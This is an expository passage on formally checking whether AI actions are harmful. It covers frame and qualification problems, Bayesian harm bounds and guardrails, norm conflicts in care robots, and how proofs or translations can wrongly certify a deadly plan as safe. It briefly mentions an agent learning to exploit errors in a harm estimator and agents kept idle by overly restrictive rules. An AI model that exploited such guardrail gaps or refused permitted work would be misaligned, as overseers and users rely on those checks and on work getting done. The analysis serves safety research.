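Knowledge about what stays the same after an action can also be incomplete. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove that someone who looks up a person's number in the phone book and dials it will get into a conversation with them. The proof failed because their premises didn't imply that the caller would still have a telephone after looking in the book, or that the other person would still be at home.

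The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes could add a premise by hand for each unchanged fact, but they noted that *n* actions and *m* changeable facts might require *mn* such premises. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is up to 100,000 premises.

The problem can cause a prover to miss a danger. Suppose the chatbot tells the user to shut the garage door, fill the generator's tank and start the engine. Shutting the door makes the garage a closed room. But unless some premise implies that filling the tank leaves the door shut, the prover can't show that the garage is still closed when the engine starts. It therefore can't prove harm, even though it has every rule about carbon monoxide.

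In 1991, Reiter proposed writing one statement for each changeable fact instead. For example, the door is shut after an action if and only if the action shuts it, or it was already shut and the action doesn't open it. This takes 1,000 statements rather than 100,000. Each statement relies on a complete list of the actions that change its fact, so the one about the door makes a small closed-world assumption about what can open or shut it.

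### The ramification problem

A knowledge base can also omit an action's indirect effects. Suppose Anna, a hospital patient, gets oxygen through a hose from the wall, and a robot's knowledge base records only that moving her bed changes where the bed is. It treats everything else as unchanged, so the robot can prove that Anna will still be getting oxygen after it wheels her down the corridor, even though the move would disconnect the hose.

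Jeffrey Finger described this as the ramification problem in his 1987 doctoral thesis. It is more dangerous here than the frame problem because it leads the system to prove falsely that an action is safe, while the frame problem only stops the system from proving that an action is harmful.

Nobody can list every indirect effect of every action, so engineers write general constraints and use a prover to derive the effects. But a constraint doesn't specify what causes what. For example, suppose an industrial press closes whenever both of its buttons are down. The left button is already down and a worker's hand is in the press when a robot pushes the right button. The constraint is satisfied if the press closes, but also if the left button pops up and the press stays open. Each outcome changes just one fact besides the right button, so a program that looks for the smallest change can't choose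 between them. To rule out the second outcome, engineers have to specify that the buttons move the press, using a consequence rule or an equation like those in HERA.

### The qualification problem

McCarthy and Hayes also noticed that their rule about phone calls had exceptions. The page with the number may be missing, the caller may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, or the phone system may be out of order. Writing each exception into the rule is impractical because people can always think of more. McCarthy later named this the qualification problem.

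Rules about harm have exceptions too. Running an engine in a closed garage won't poison anyone if a pipe carries the exhaust outdoors. If the engineers overlook this exception, the system withholds some harmless advice. Overlooking exceptions to a rule about safety is worse, because the system can then prove that a deadly plan is safe. For example, a rule might imply that people in a room with a carbon monoxide alarm will wake up in time, but the battery may be flat, the sleeper may be deaf, or someone may have put the alarm in a drawer.

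If they add the exceptions as conditions, the prover has to show that the battery is charged, the sleeper can hear and the alarm isn't in a drawer before it can apply the rule. It will rarely have all these facts, so it can rarely use the rule to prove that anything is safe.

### Searches that never end

McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, separates the epistemological part of AI, which concerns facts about the world, from the heuristic part, which concerns the search for solutions. A prover can fail in either part. It may lack the premises needed to prove that an act is harmful, in which case it may search forever, or it may have them but not find the proof in time.

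Here is a case where the search doesn't end. A visitor with an infection enters the ward, and the knowledge base contains two lines:

- Infected(visitor)
- For all x: if Infected(x), then there is a y such that Infects(x, y) and Infected(y)

We want to know whether it follows that a chain of infections leads from the visitor to Anna. A simple prover derives that the visitor infects someone, who infects someone else, and so on forever, without ever reaching Anna.

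We can see that no proof exists, and a program can show this by finding a counter-model, such as one where the visitor and a nurse keep reinfecting each other while Anna stays well. But if we add the premise that no chain of infections leads back to the person who started it, every situation that fits the premises contains infinitely many people. A program that tries finite situations one by one then never finds a counter-model.

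A more sophisticated program could handle this case, but no program can handle every case. First-order premises can describe any computer program step by step, so a method that always recognised when no proof exists could also determine which programs run forever, and Turing proved that this is impossible.

In practice, people give the prover a time limit. If the time runs out, the prover has not shown whether the action is harmful. TPTP, the library of test problems, has separate labels for a theorem, a statement with a counter-model and a timeout. A system that treats a timeout as if no proof existed makes its moral verdicts depend on the speed of its computer. With a two-second limit, Bringsjord and colleagues' program would not have found its proof that a gun must stay unlocked, which took three seconds.

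More knowledge can make this worse, because each additional rule gives the prover more to try. A proof that takes a second with eleven premises may take hours with SUMO's 80,000 statements. Provers therefore often start by selecting the premises that look relevant, but if they leave out line 7, the prover again misses the danger.

Engineers can restrict the language to guarantee that the search ends. If no rule introduces new individuals, as "there is a y" does, and the knowledge base names finitely many people and things, the system can derive only finitely many facts. But the system then can't represent harm to somebody it has no name for, such as a neighbour who might be in the garage.

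### Default rules and answer sets

A default rule lets a system draw a conclusion unless there is evidence against it. In Reiter's 1980 formulation, if A holds and B is consistent with everything else the system has derived, the system may conclude B. For example, if a room is a garage and nothing implies that it is open, the system concludes that it is closed. It then withholds advice to run a generator in "the garage", even if the advice doesn't mention the door. If it learns that the door is open, it withdraws the conclusion that the garage is closed. This reasoning is called non-monotonic because the system may have to withdraw conclusions when it learns new facts, whereas in classical logic new premises can only add conclusions.

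Defaults looked like a natural solution to the frame problem, because a single default that facts stay the same unless something changes them could replace thousands of statements. McCarthy (1985) agreed with Drew McDermott that formalizing non-monotonic reasoning essentially solved the narrow version of the problem.

In 1986, Steve Hanks and McDermott published a counterexample, the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The knowledge base states that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. We expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait, so that Fred dies. His death is then the only exception to the default that facts persist. But if the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no stated reason, Fred survives, and there is again only one exception. The formalisms that Hanks and McDermott examined gave no grounds for preferring the first story, so a system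 using them couldn't conclude that the shot would kill Fred.

Answer set programming, which is based on 1988 work by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz, can avoid this problem. Here, "not p" means that the program has no derivation of p. An answer set contains exactly the conclusions that follow from the rules when "not p" is treated as true for every p outside the set and false for every p in it. In a standard program for the shooting, the gun becomes unloaded only if some rule derives this. No rule does, so Fred dies in the only answer set.

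Answer set programs also have a stronger "not", which requires a proof that a statement is false. Gelfond and Lifschitz illustrated the difference with a school bus at a railway crossing. With the weaker "not", the bus may cross whenever the program cannot prove that a train is coming, even if the driver's view is blocked. With the stronger one, it may cross only if the program can prove that no train is coming. Engineers can therefore choose a default for each condition, which seems much better than a single default for the whole system.

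However, people can only write defaults for gaps they expect. A default about garage doors helps because users often forget to mention the door, but nobody would think to write one for the missing rule about petrol engines. Most answer set programs also work with a finite list of named things, so they have the same problem with the neighbour. If a program has several answer sets, its designers have to decide whether a death in one of them is enough to forbid an action.

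### Unknown as a third value

A system can also store "unknown" as a third value alongside true and false. A condition with several parts is then false if any part is false, true if all parts are true, and unknown otherwise.

*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses three truth values (true, false and unknown) in an agent that repairs simulated factories. A language model proposes repairs, and a program checks them against an ontology. Each condition compares a reading from a machine with an expected value, and counts as unknown if there is no reading. A false condition blocks the action, but an unknown one doesn't. The program reports unknown conditions so that the agent can inspect the machine. Some actions also need a confirmed explanation of the fault, which requires every condition for that explanation to be true.

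On 36 tasks in medium-sized factories, the agent did better than its rivals, three of which appear here:

| System | Faults repaired | Wrong repairs per task |
|---|---|---|
| OntoAct | 83.3% | 2.4 |
| IfR (rules in ordinary language) | 66.7% | 11.9 |
| WALL-E (executable rules) | 36.1% | 10.1 |
| NeSyC (answer set programs) | 0% | 0 |

NeSyC made no repairs, so it made no wrong ones. In a separate test, a survival game, Lee and colleagues found that NeSyC had learned overly restrictive conditions. These blocked its plans and left it waiting repeatedly, which illustrates how a restrictive default can keep an agent from acting.

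The systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the third value contributed. Letting an agent act when conditions are unknown is also reasonable in a game where a wrong repair wastes a turn, but it would be reckless when the danger is carbon monoxide.

Three-valued logic can also miss a danger that classical logic reveals. Suppose running a generator in the living room may kill someone if the window is shut, and also if it is open, but we don't know which it is. A three-valued system that checks each rule separately treats both conditions as unknown, so it can't derive whether the action may cause death. A classical prover can derive that it may, because the window must be either shut or open and the danger exists in both cases.

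### Asking for the missing fact

When a fact is missing, the system can ask about it, and it can find a useful question by working backwards from the harm. Running the generator would emit carbon monoxide if the generator were a combustion engine, so the system asks whether it is one. This works even without line 7, because the system derives the question from the rule about combustion engines, which it still has. If that rule were missing too, the system could not derive the question.

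Asking also takes time, and people sometimes answer incorrectly. For example, a user may say that a garage is ventilated when it only has a small window. A system that asked about every unknown fact would be unusable, since most facts about the world are unknown to it. Designers need a way to decide which unknowns matter, and it helps to know how likely each one is to lead to harm.

### Bounding the probability of harm

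*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses probabilities to deal with incomplete knowledge. It considers a list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that an action will cause harm. It assumes that one of the theories is true, but that nobody knows which.

An agent may have several theories about the harm its actions would cause, one of which is right, without knowing which. If it averages their predictions, the wrong theories may outweigh the right one. Following the theory that predicts the most harm is safe, but a single absurd theory could then rule out every action. The solution is to follow the most pessimistic theory among those that are still plausible.

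To measure plausibility, they use Bayes' rule. A theory's probability after the data is proportional to its probability before the data (its prior) times the probability it gave to the data. Here is an invented example with four theories about the generator:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Probability that running it kills someone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 9% | 40% |
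| D | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average is about 5 per cent. For the cautious estimate, we choose a number α between 0 and 1 and go down the list, keeping each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. If α is 0.05, we keep C, because 9 per cent is more than 0.05 × 99 per cent, and drop D, because 1 per cent is less than 0.05 × 100 per cent. Of the remaining theories, C gives the highest risk, so the cautious estimate is 40 per cent. A system that rejects actions with a risk above 10 per cent would permit this one if it used the average but reject it if it used the cautious estimate.

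The main result limits the chance that this estimate is ever too low. Let δ be the chance of this that we are willing to accept. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the estimate for any action. This holds even if the observations depend on one another, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

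A simpler result holds when observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. We multiply each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and choose the theory with the highest product, which is again C in the example. After enough data, the chosen theory predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true one does. But the result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

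Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. If every theory on the list treats petrol engines as harmless, all the committee members agree and the estimate is low, just as when line 7 is missing. Nobody knows the prior of the true theory either, so nobody can be sure that α is small enough. If that prior is one in a million and we accept a 5 per cent chance of failure, α has to be below 1 in 20 million. The system then has to take very improbable theories into account, and some of them will predict disaster.

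### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. The agent's goal is to get high payouts, which conflicts with safety. It starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about how the arms pay and plays up to 25 rounds. A guardrail, a program that checks actions before the agent takes them, rejects any arm whose estimated risk is above a limit.

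When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. It rejected hardly any when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that uses the simple average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. But a guarantee with a 5 per cent chance of failure requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000, which is in the range where the agent earned little reward in this test.

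Even a guardrail with the true theory didn't prevent explosions when the limit was 10 per cent. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk in each of 25 rounds has a 93 per cent chance of blowing up the machine. One would expect risk to accumulate like this under any limit that applies to each act separately.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first of six open problems. The others include calculating the probabilities quickly enough, stating in ordinary language what counts as harm, and correcting for errors in a learned estimate, since an agent might learn to exploit them.

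### Handing control to a mentor

They suggested that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help with the excessive caution. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) develop a version of this idea in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it initially believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

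The agent hands control to a trusted mentor for one step if even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. With L = 1,000, a 0.2 per cent chance of a permanent disaster is enough to push an otherwise perfect plan below this threshold. To learn, the agent also hands over control at random, with a probability of 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps. They also prove that if an event has a sufficiently simple description, the agent's own choices never cause it before a mentor has. The agent therefore needs mentors who avoid harm, but not a definition of harm. But if a mentor once runs a generator in a closed garage, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. No computer can run this idealized agent exactly, and the proofs again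 assume that the true environment is among the agent's models.

### Guardrails for a predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which cites the 2024 bound, proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail for such a system. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

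This measure is very sensitive to small risks. An answer that raises the probability of a death from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 30 to 50 per cent adds only 0.85. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds far more expected deaths. A limit on the increase in probability itself would avoid this.

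Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail. They group predictors by how well they fit the training objective and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. The chance is at most this share times the largest factor by which training can increase it. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. But they acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem describes what would make such a system safe but doesn't prove that any particular system is safe.

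The guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, so it treats withholding as the cautious choice, which isn't true for the choking child. The theorem also measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would derive from the training data. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards. The guarantee therefore depends on the data containing evidence of the danger, whereas the 2024 work needed the true theory to be on the list.

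Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, suggests that such a predictor could report a set of probabilities instead of a single number, mainly because a prediction can change what people do, so several predictions may each come true if the system announces them. With a set, a guardrail could release the answer, withhold it, or defer. If the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 40 per cent and the limit was 10 per cent, the system could pass the question to a person, who may know that petrol engines produce carbon monoxide.

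## When rules change or conflict

Adding a missing rule, such as "petrol engines are combustion engines", lets a system prove more harms than before. Adding an exception to a moral rule is harder, because the system has to withdraw a conclusion it could already prove.

### Exceptions to "do not cut a person"

Suppose a hospital robot starts with this rule, in which Cuts(a) means that action a cuts a person:

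1. For all a: if Cuts(a), then Forbidden(a)

The robot can prove that removing Anna's appendix is forbidden. Her doctors therefore add an exception for operations with consent:

2. For all a: if Operation(a) and Consent(a), then not Forbidden(a)

In classical logic, line 2 doesn't cancel the earlier proof, because every premise of that proof is still there. Logicians call this monotonicity, and it follows from the definition of entailment. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. A new premise can rule out some of these situations, but the conclusion stays true in the rest. The robot can now prove both that the operation is forbidden and that it isn't.

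The doctors have to replace line 1 instead:

- For all a: if Cuts(a) and not (Operation(a) and Consent(a)), then Forbidden(a)

Then someone points out that a patient may consent under threat, so they have to rewrite the rule again:

- For all a: if Cuts(a) and not (Operation(a) and Consent(a) and not Coerced(a)), then Forbidden(a)

With non-monotonic rules, the doctors can leave the earlier lines alone. As in default reasoning about missing facts, "not" here means that the system can't derive something:

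- Forbidden(a) if Cuts(a) and not Excused(a)
- Excused(a) if Operation(a) and Consent(a) and not Invalid(a)
- Invalid(a) if Coerced(a)

With only the rule about Forbidden, the robot can't derive any excuse, so all cutting is forbidden. Adding the rule about Excused makes Anna's operation no longer forbidden, and adding the rule about Invalid makes it forbidden again if someone threatened her. This works because the original rule already allowed for excuses. It also means the robot treats her consent as valid if nobody has recorded the threat.

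### Nested "unless" clauses

People usually state exceptions with the word "unless". In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a method for collecting social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules from lawyers, ethicists and other experts. Their main example is a robot in a nursing home. If a user asks it to open the curtains, it should open them unless the user is undressed. In that case, it should keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

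Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such rules into classical logic. They first define "p unless q" as "if not q, then p". For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" implies that she attends if she isn't in Rome, but not that she stays away if she is, because she may join remotely. The words "in which case" introduce what holds if q is true.

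Take a rule of the form "if C0, then D0, unless C1, in which case D1, unless C2, in which case D2". It becomes three formulas:

- If C0 and not C1, then D0
- If C0 and C1 and not C2, then D1
- If C0 and C1 and C2, then D2

For the curtains, this gives:

- If asks and dressed, then must_open
- If asks and not dressed and not distressed, then must_not_open and must_explain
- If asks and not dressed and distressed, then must_open

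Suppose an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains and isn't highly distressed. Only the formula with "not dressed and not distressed" applies, so the robot must keep the curtains closed and explain why. If she is highly distressed, only the last formula applies, and the robot must open them.

The translation automates what Anna's doctors did by hand. If the nursing home wants another exception, for when someone is taking photographs through the window, engineers add it to the English rule and retranslate the whole rule. The new translation restricts the last formula to cases where nobody is taking photographs and adds a fourth formula for cases where somebody is.

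Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in Prolog and as an answer set program. In these versions, the user counts as undressed unless the robot has recorded that she is dressed. So if its camera fails, the robot keeps the curtains closed unless it has recorded that she is highly distressed. If the rule used the predicate "undressed" instead, the robot would open them.

Even this simple pattern has more than one reading. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the last "unless" clause priority over the others. Suppose the last clause says that the robot should call a nurse, rather than open the curtains, if the user is highly distressed. Under the formulas above, the robot must still open the curtains if she is highly distressed but dressed, because distress matters only when she is undressed. If the last clause takes priority whenever its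 condition is true, the robot calls a nurse.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) argue that treating "unless" as a logical connective leads to inconsistencies, and they replace it with a chain of "if" and "else if". Their version of the curtain rule gives the same verdicts. But the general pattern they print starts with "if C0, then D0". If C0 is the user's request, a program following this pattern would open the curtains without checking whether the user is dressed.

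### A fall and a smoke alarm

At most one of the three curtain formulas applies at a time, so they can't clash. Separate rules can. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give these two for a home-care robot:

- **Smoke:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall:** when someone is lying on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person doesn't assent, in which case don't call for 4 minutes.

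Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds 30 seconds later. The robot has to call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but it must also wait four minutes before calling. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls this a situational conflict, meaning that in some feasible situation, two rules apply and one requires something that clashes with the other.

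Calinescu and colleagues describe two tools for finding such conflicts. One uses a model checker to search for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. The other examines the whole set of rules, and also checks whether the set fails to prevent harm or blocks useful behaviour.

One proposal is to shorten the ban on calling to one minute. The robot can then obey both rules, but may have to wait up to a minute before reporting a fire. Letting a fire override the refusal seems better, because a fire can also kill the neighbours.

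A theorem prover finds no contradiction between must_open and must_not_open until someone adds an axiom that they can't both be true. The same applies to the labels "Obligatory" and "Forbidden".

### How a contradiction permits a lethal dose

Sometimes the same act fulfils a duty and breaks a ban. Olson and Forbus discuss a surgeon who ought to cure a patient but has to cut the patient to do so. In standard deontic logic, this leads to a contradiction:

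1. The surgeon ought to cure the patient: O(cure).
2. Curing the patient entails cutting, which is a harm: if cure, then harm.
3. So, by inheritance, the surgeon ought to cause harm: O(harm).
4. Harm is forbidden: O(not harm).
5. Duties never conflict in this logic, so line 4 implies that it is not the case that O(harm).

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so a classical prover can derive anything from them, including that a lethal dose is permitted, even though no premise mentions one. The contradictory rules about Anna's tablet allowed the robot to set fire to the ward for the same reason.

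Most provers prove a statement by assuming that it is false and searching for a contradiction. If the premises already contradict each other, the prover can find a contradiction without using this assumption. Pease and Schulz, in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, therefore treat a proof as worthless if the assumption doesn't appear in it. This check takes almost no extra work, so any system that proves moral verdicts should include it. It can miss some cases, because a proof that uses the assumption may still contain contradictory premises.

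### Warnings, weights and defeat

Olson and Forbus welcome the surgeon's contradiction as a warning. People could respond by comparing the degrees of harm, or remove the dilemma by improving the world, for instance by inventing anaesthesia. Their own system seems safe from the lethal dose, because its if-then rules don't let it derive unrelated conclusions from a contradiction. Such a warning helps someone reviewing the rules, but it is less useful to a robot that has to act now, and a hospital would get the same warning before every operation.

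Another way to resolve a conflict between rules is to decide which matters more. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give each norm a weight and choose the decision with the smallest total weight of violations. If failing to cure the patient has a weight of 10 and harming the patient has a weight of 3, the surgeon should operate. They distinguish the best decision given the agent's beliefs from the best decision given the facts. The two can differ, for example if the surgeon wrongly believes the patient has consented.

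If violations are weighted, many small ones can outweigh a grave one. With the scores from Winfield's robot, for example, three collisions would outweigh a fall. A strict ranking like the uncrewed aircraft's prevents this, but it is too coarse, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh even a slightly graver one.

In defeasible deontic logic, a rule applies by default unless another rule defeats it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) builds such a system on default logic. It accepts "credulous" conclusions, which are those supported by at least one consistent way of applying the defaults. One way of applying the surgeon's rules supports operating and another supports not cutting. The system never combines the two, so nothing follows about a lethal dose. But it can't tell the surgeon what to do unless someone adds a rule about which duty defeats the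 other.

### Karli's medical records

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, propose rules of this kind for an assistant whose user, Karli, keeps changing her instructions. The assistant treats sharing her information as forbidden unless she has given a permission that covers it. A prohibition defeats this permission in two cases:

- Karli stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything the permission covers.
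- The prohibition covers the act in question but only part of what the permission covers. Here the order doesn't matter.

Suppose Karli tells the assistant that it may share her medical records but must not tell her husband about her prescriptions. The assistant may share everything in the records except the prescriptions with her husband, whichever instruction came first. If she asks it to share her health conditions with her children and later says "Do not share my medical records", it may not share any of her records with them. If she gives these two instructions in the opposite order, it may tell the children about her health conditions.

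These rules also handle surgery without any rewriting. A hospital can first forbid cutting people, then permit operations with consent, and then forbid operations if the consent was coerced. Each new instruction is an exception to the one before. But if the hospital later repeats "do not cut people" in a safety notice, the notice counts as a later prohibition on every operation, so all surgery is forbidden again.

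The rules only filter plans the assistant already has, so "You must share my health conditions with my children" has the same effect as "you may". Similarly, a duty to cure would only permit the surgeon to operate. This makes conflicts easier to resolve, but the surgeon's case is hard because doing nothing is also wrong, and the rules leave that out.

Olson and colleagues prove that the assistant never concludes that an act is both permissible and impermissible. The proof covers every instruction Karli may later give, so nobody has to repeat it when she changes her mind. But the proof guarantees very little, because the assistant calls an act impermissible exactly when it can't derive that the act is permissible.

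They tested the approach with a chatbot, SocialBot, on 1,536 artificial dialogues covering the different types of conflict. It answered every question correctly. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells the bot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say."

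Plato may well have meant the juice as an exception. The researchers supplied the correct answers themselves, so the perfect score shows that the bot follows their rules, not that users would agree with those rules. The approach also handles only one person's norms at a time, so it can't weigh a patient's wishes against a doctor's.

### Contradictions in SUMO

A handful of moral rules may be consistent while the ontology behind them isn't. In 2017, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, reported an automated search of a version of SUMO with 55,588 formulas. Provers can rarely find a contradiction in so large a set, so the search works on small parts of it:

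1. Pick a symbol, such as a predicate.
2. Collect the axioms that are most relevant to it.
3. Give a prover three seconds to find a contradiction in them.

The researchers tested 48,600 such subsets and found contradictions in 653. All the contradictions involved the same faulty axiom, which used the wrong predicate to define the union of two classes. After removing it, they found no more. But the prover had run out of time on 85 per cent of the subsets, so SUMO may well have contained other contradictions.

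They also tested their tools on deliberate errors by removing a necessary assumption from over 6,000 statements in Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics. They then searched for contradictions and corrected the statements responsible. They found 53 of the faulty statements before the search stopped finding contradictions, and then 29 more with a different prover. Over 3,000 faulty statements were still in the test files, which suggests that a search can stop finding contradictions long before a knowledge base is free of errors.

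Pease and Schulz write that people typically find a few contradictions in SUMO each year. In one search, they generated 45,387 subsets of SUMO and ran a prover on them for over a day. The prover found a contradiction with a 120-step proof. According to one axiom, anything located in an air stream is a gas. From this, the prover derived that the United Nations is a gas, but SUMO classifies it as a collection, and a collection can't be a gas. They repaired the axiom by replacing "located in" with "part of", since a bird can fly through an air stream without being a gas.

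The axiom as printed in the paper also uses mismatched variables, ?AIR in its if-part and ?AR in its then-part. Read literally, it means that if anything is located in an air stream, then everything is a gas. This would explain how the United Nations became involved, because none of the listed premises places it in an air stream. If the misspelling is in SUMO and not just in the paper, the paper's repair hides the mistake instead of correcting it.

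In classical logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so two conflicting statements about the weather are enough to prove that a lethal dose is permitted. This rarely matters in practice, because provers select premises that look relevant. Pease and Schulz point out that people used the SUMO ontology productively and accurately while it still contained contradictions.

Consistency isn't enough either, because a translated ontology can be consistent even if the translation has changed its meaning, as Benzmüller and Ziener (2013) warn in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*. Goertzel's translation, for example, lost the concept of permission.

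### A house whose values depend on the context

Moral considerations can also change from hour to hour. For example, people want to be able to see in the evening, but not while they are asleep. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues designed the JUNO system in 2021 to handle such changes, and describe it in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. The smart home that would not evacuate also runs on JUNO, but with different moral principles.

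JUNO starts from a default ethical encoding, which means the rules, priorities or utilities that represent moral considerations in a system. In one example, safety is worth 50, being able to see 10 and using electricity −1. Each context then has a guard formula, which determines when the context applies, and an update to the encoding:

- **Guard "day":** people can see without turning on the lights.
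- **Guard "night":** being able to see is worth 0, and being awake is worth −1.

The house repeats the following steps:

1. It updates its beliefs from its sensors.
2. It returns to the default encoding.
3. It applies the update of every context whose guard is true.
4. It uses HERA to work out which actions are permissible.
5. It carries out one of these actions, or does nothing if there are none.

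Several guards can be true at once. Suppose a designer adds a context with the guard "night and awake", in which being able to see is worth 10. When someone is awake at night, the guard "night" is also true, and its update sets that value to 0. The result would depend on which update the house applies last.

Dennis and colleagues therefore require contexts to be consistent. If two guards can be true together, their updates must agree on every utility they both set, and on whether something affects a person positively or negatively if both specify this. To meet this condition, the designer could change the guard "night" to "night and asleep". As in classical logic, adding the exception means rewriting the rule it modifies, because a specific context can't override a general one in JUNO. Dennis and colleagues leave the handling of conflicting contexts for later work.

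The condition also doesn't cover goals. A context can add goals but not remove any, so two consistent contexts may still give the house goals it can't achieve together.

### The evacuation property

The smart home in the case study can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate everyone. Dennis and colleagues used the model checker AJPF to prove this property:

- Always: if B(fire), then eventually D(evacuate)

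B(fire) means the house believes there is a fire, and D(evacuate) means it has tried to evacuate. AJPF checked every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change. The property held for both a utilitarian and a Kantian version of the house.

The Kantian rule only forbids actions. On a quiet evening, it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights. The Kantian house therefore uses the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions, so whether it evacuates in a fire also depends on the utilities.

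The property has no deadline, so a house that turned on the games console first and tried to evacuate an hour later would satisfy it. For a real house, engineers should prove a stronger property, for example that evacuation is the next thing the house does.

### Proving it again after an edit

Dennis and colleagues expect people to edit the encoding, for instance when they change their minds about how much time children should spend playing video games. The proof covers only the old encoding, and an edit that looks harmless can make the proven property false.

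In an invented example, two parents add a context with the guard "baby asleep", in which waking the baby is worth −60. They also add an equation stating that an evacuation wakes the baby. Neither addition mentions fire, but during a fire, evacuating now scores 50 − 60 = −10 and doing nothing scores 0, so the utilitarian house does nothing. The Kantian house makes the same mistake, because it uses utilities to choose among the permitted actions.

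After such an edit, someone must check that the new context is consistent with every context that can apply at the same time. The new context passes because no other context sets a value for waking the baby. They must then rerun the model checker for each version of the house and each property that matters. For the evacuation property, it returns a counterexample in which the baby is asleep, a fire starts, and the house never tries to evacuate.

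This is much more helpful than a message that the proof has failed, because the parents can see which combination of contexts causes the problem. If they tried to fix it by making waking the baby worth 0 in the context for fires, the two contexts would be inconsistent, because a fire can start while the baby is asleep. Changing the guard to "baby asleep and no fire" solves both problems.

Ten independent guards produce 1,024 combinations to check. Because the house returns to the default encoding each time, an edit to one context should affect the house's decisions only where the old or new guard is true, so a checker could in principle skip the other combinations. But a change to the default encoding can affect every decision.

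Dennis and colleagues note that a house may have to respect legal and social constraints whatever its owners prefer. A regulator could write these constraints as properties, and the house could reject any edit that violates one. But a model checker tests only the properties it is given, so the parents' first version would have passed if nobody had written the property about fires.

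## From ordinary language to a formula

The smart home's beliefs, such as "there is a fire", are already in logical form because engineers chose them in advance. A chatbot's answers are ordinary sentences, which a theorem prover can't check until another program translates them into logic. Researchers call this translation autoformalization and now mostly do it with language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from very large collections of writing.

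### Five steps and five mistakes

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot what to do about an upstairs neighbour who plays the drums all night. The chatbot drafts this answer: "Wait for him on the stairs. One shot will keep him quiet." The system releases an answer only if it can prove that every action the answer recommends is permissible. Its rules permit waiting, medical treatment and games, but do not permit shooting people.

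Checking the answer takes five steps:

1. **Pick out the actions.** The answer recommends two, waiting and firing a shot.
2. **Map the words to concepts.** "Shot" means gunfire here, so the action is an instance of Shooting in the ontology.
3. **Supply unstated facts.** The answer doesn't mention a weapon, so the program adds that the shot comes from a loaded pistol.
4. **State the claim.** For all a: if Recommends(answer, a), then Permissible(a).
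5. **Run the prover.** It finds no proof that the shooting is permissible, so the system withholds the answer.

A mistake at any of these steps can produce a valid proof that the answer is fine:

| Step | Mistake | Resulting proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the actions | The program skips the second sentence | The only action is waiting, which is permissible |
| Map the words to concepts | It reads "shot" as an injection | An injection is a medical treatment, which is permissible |
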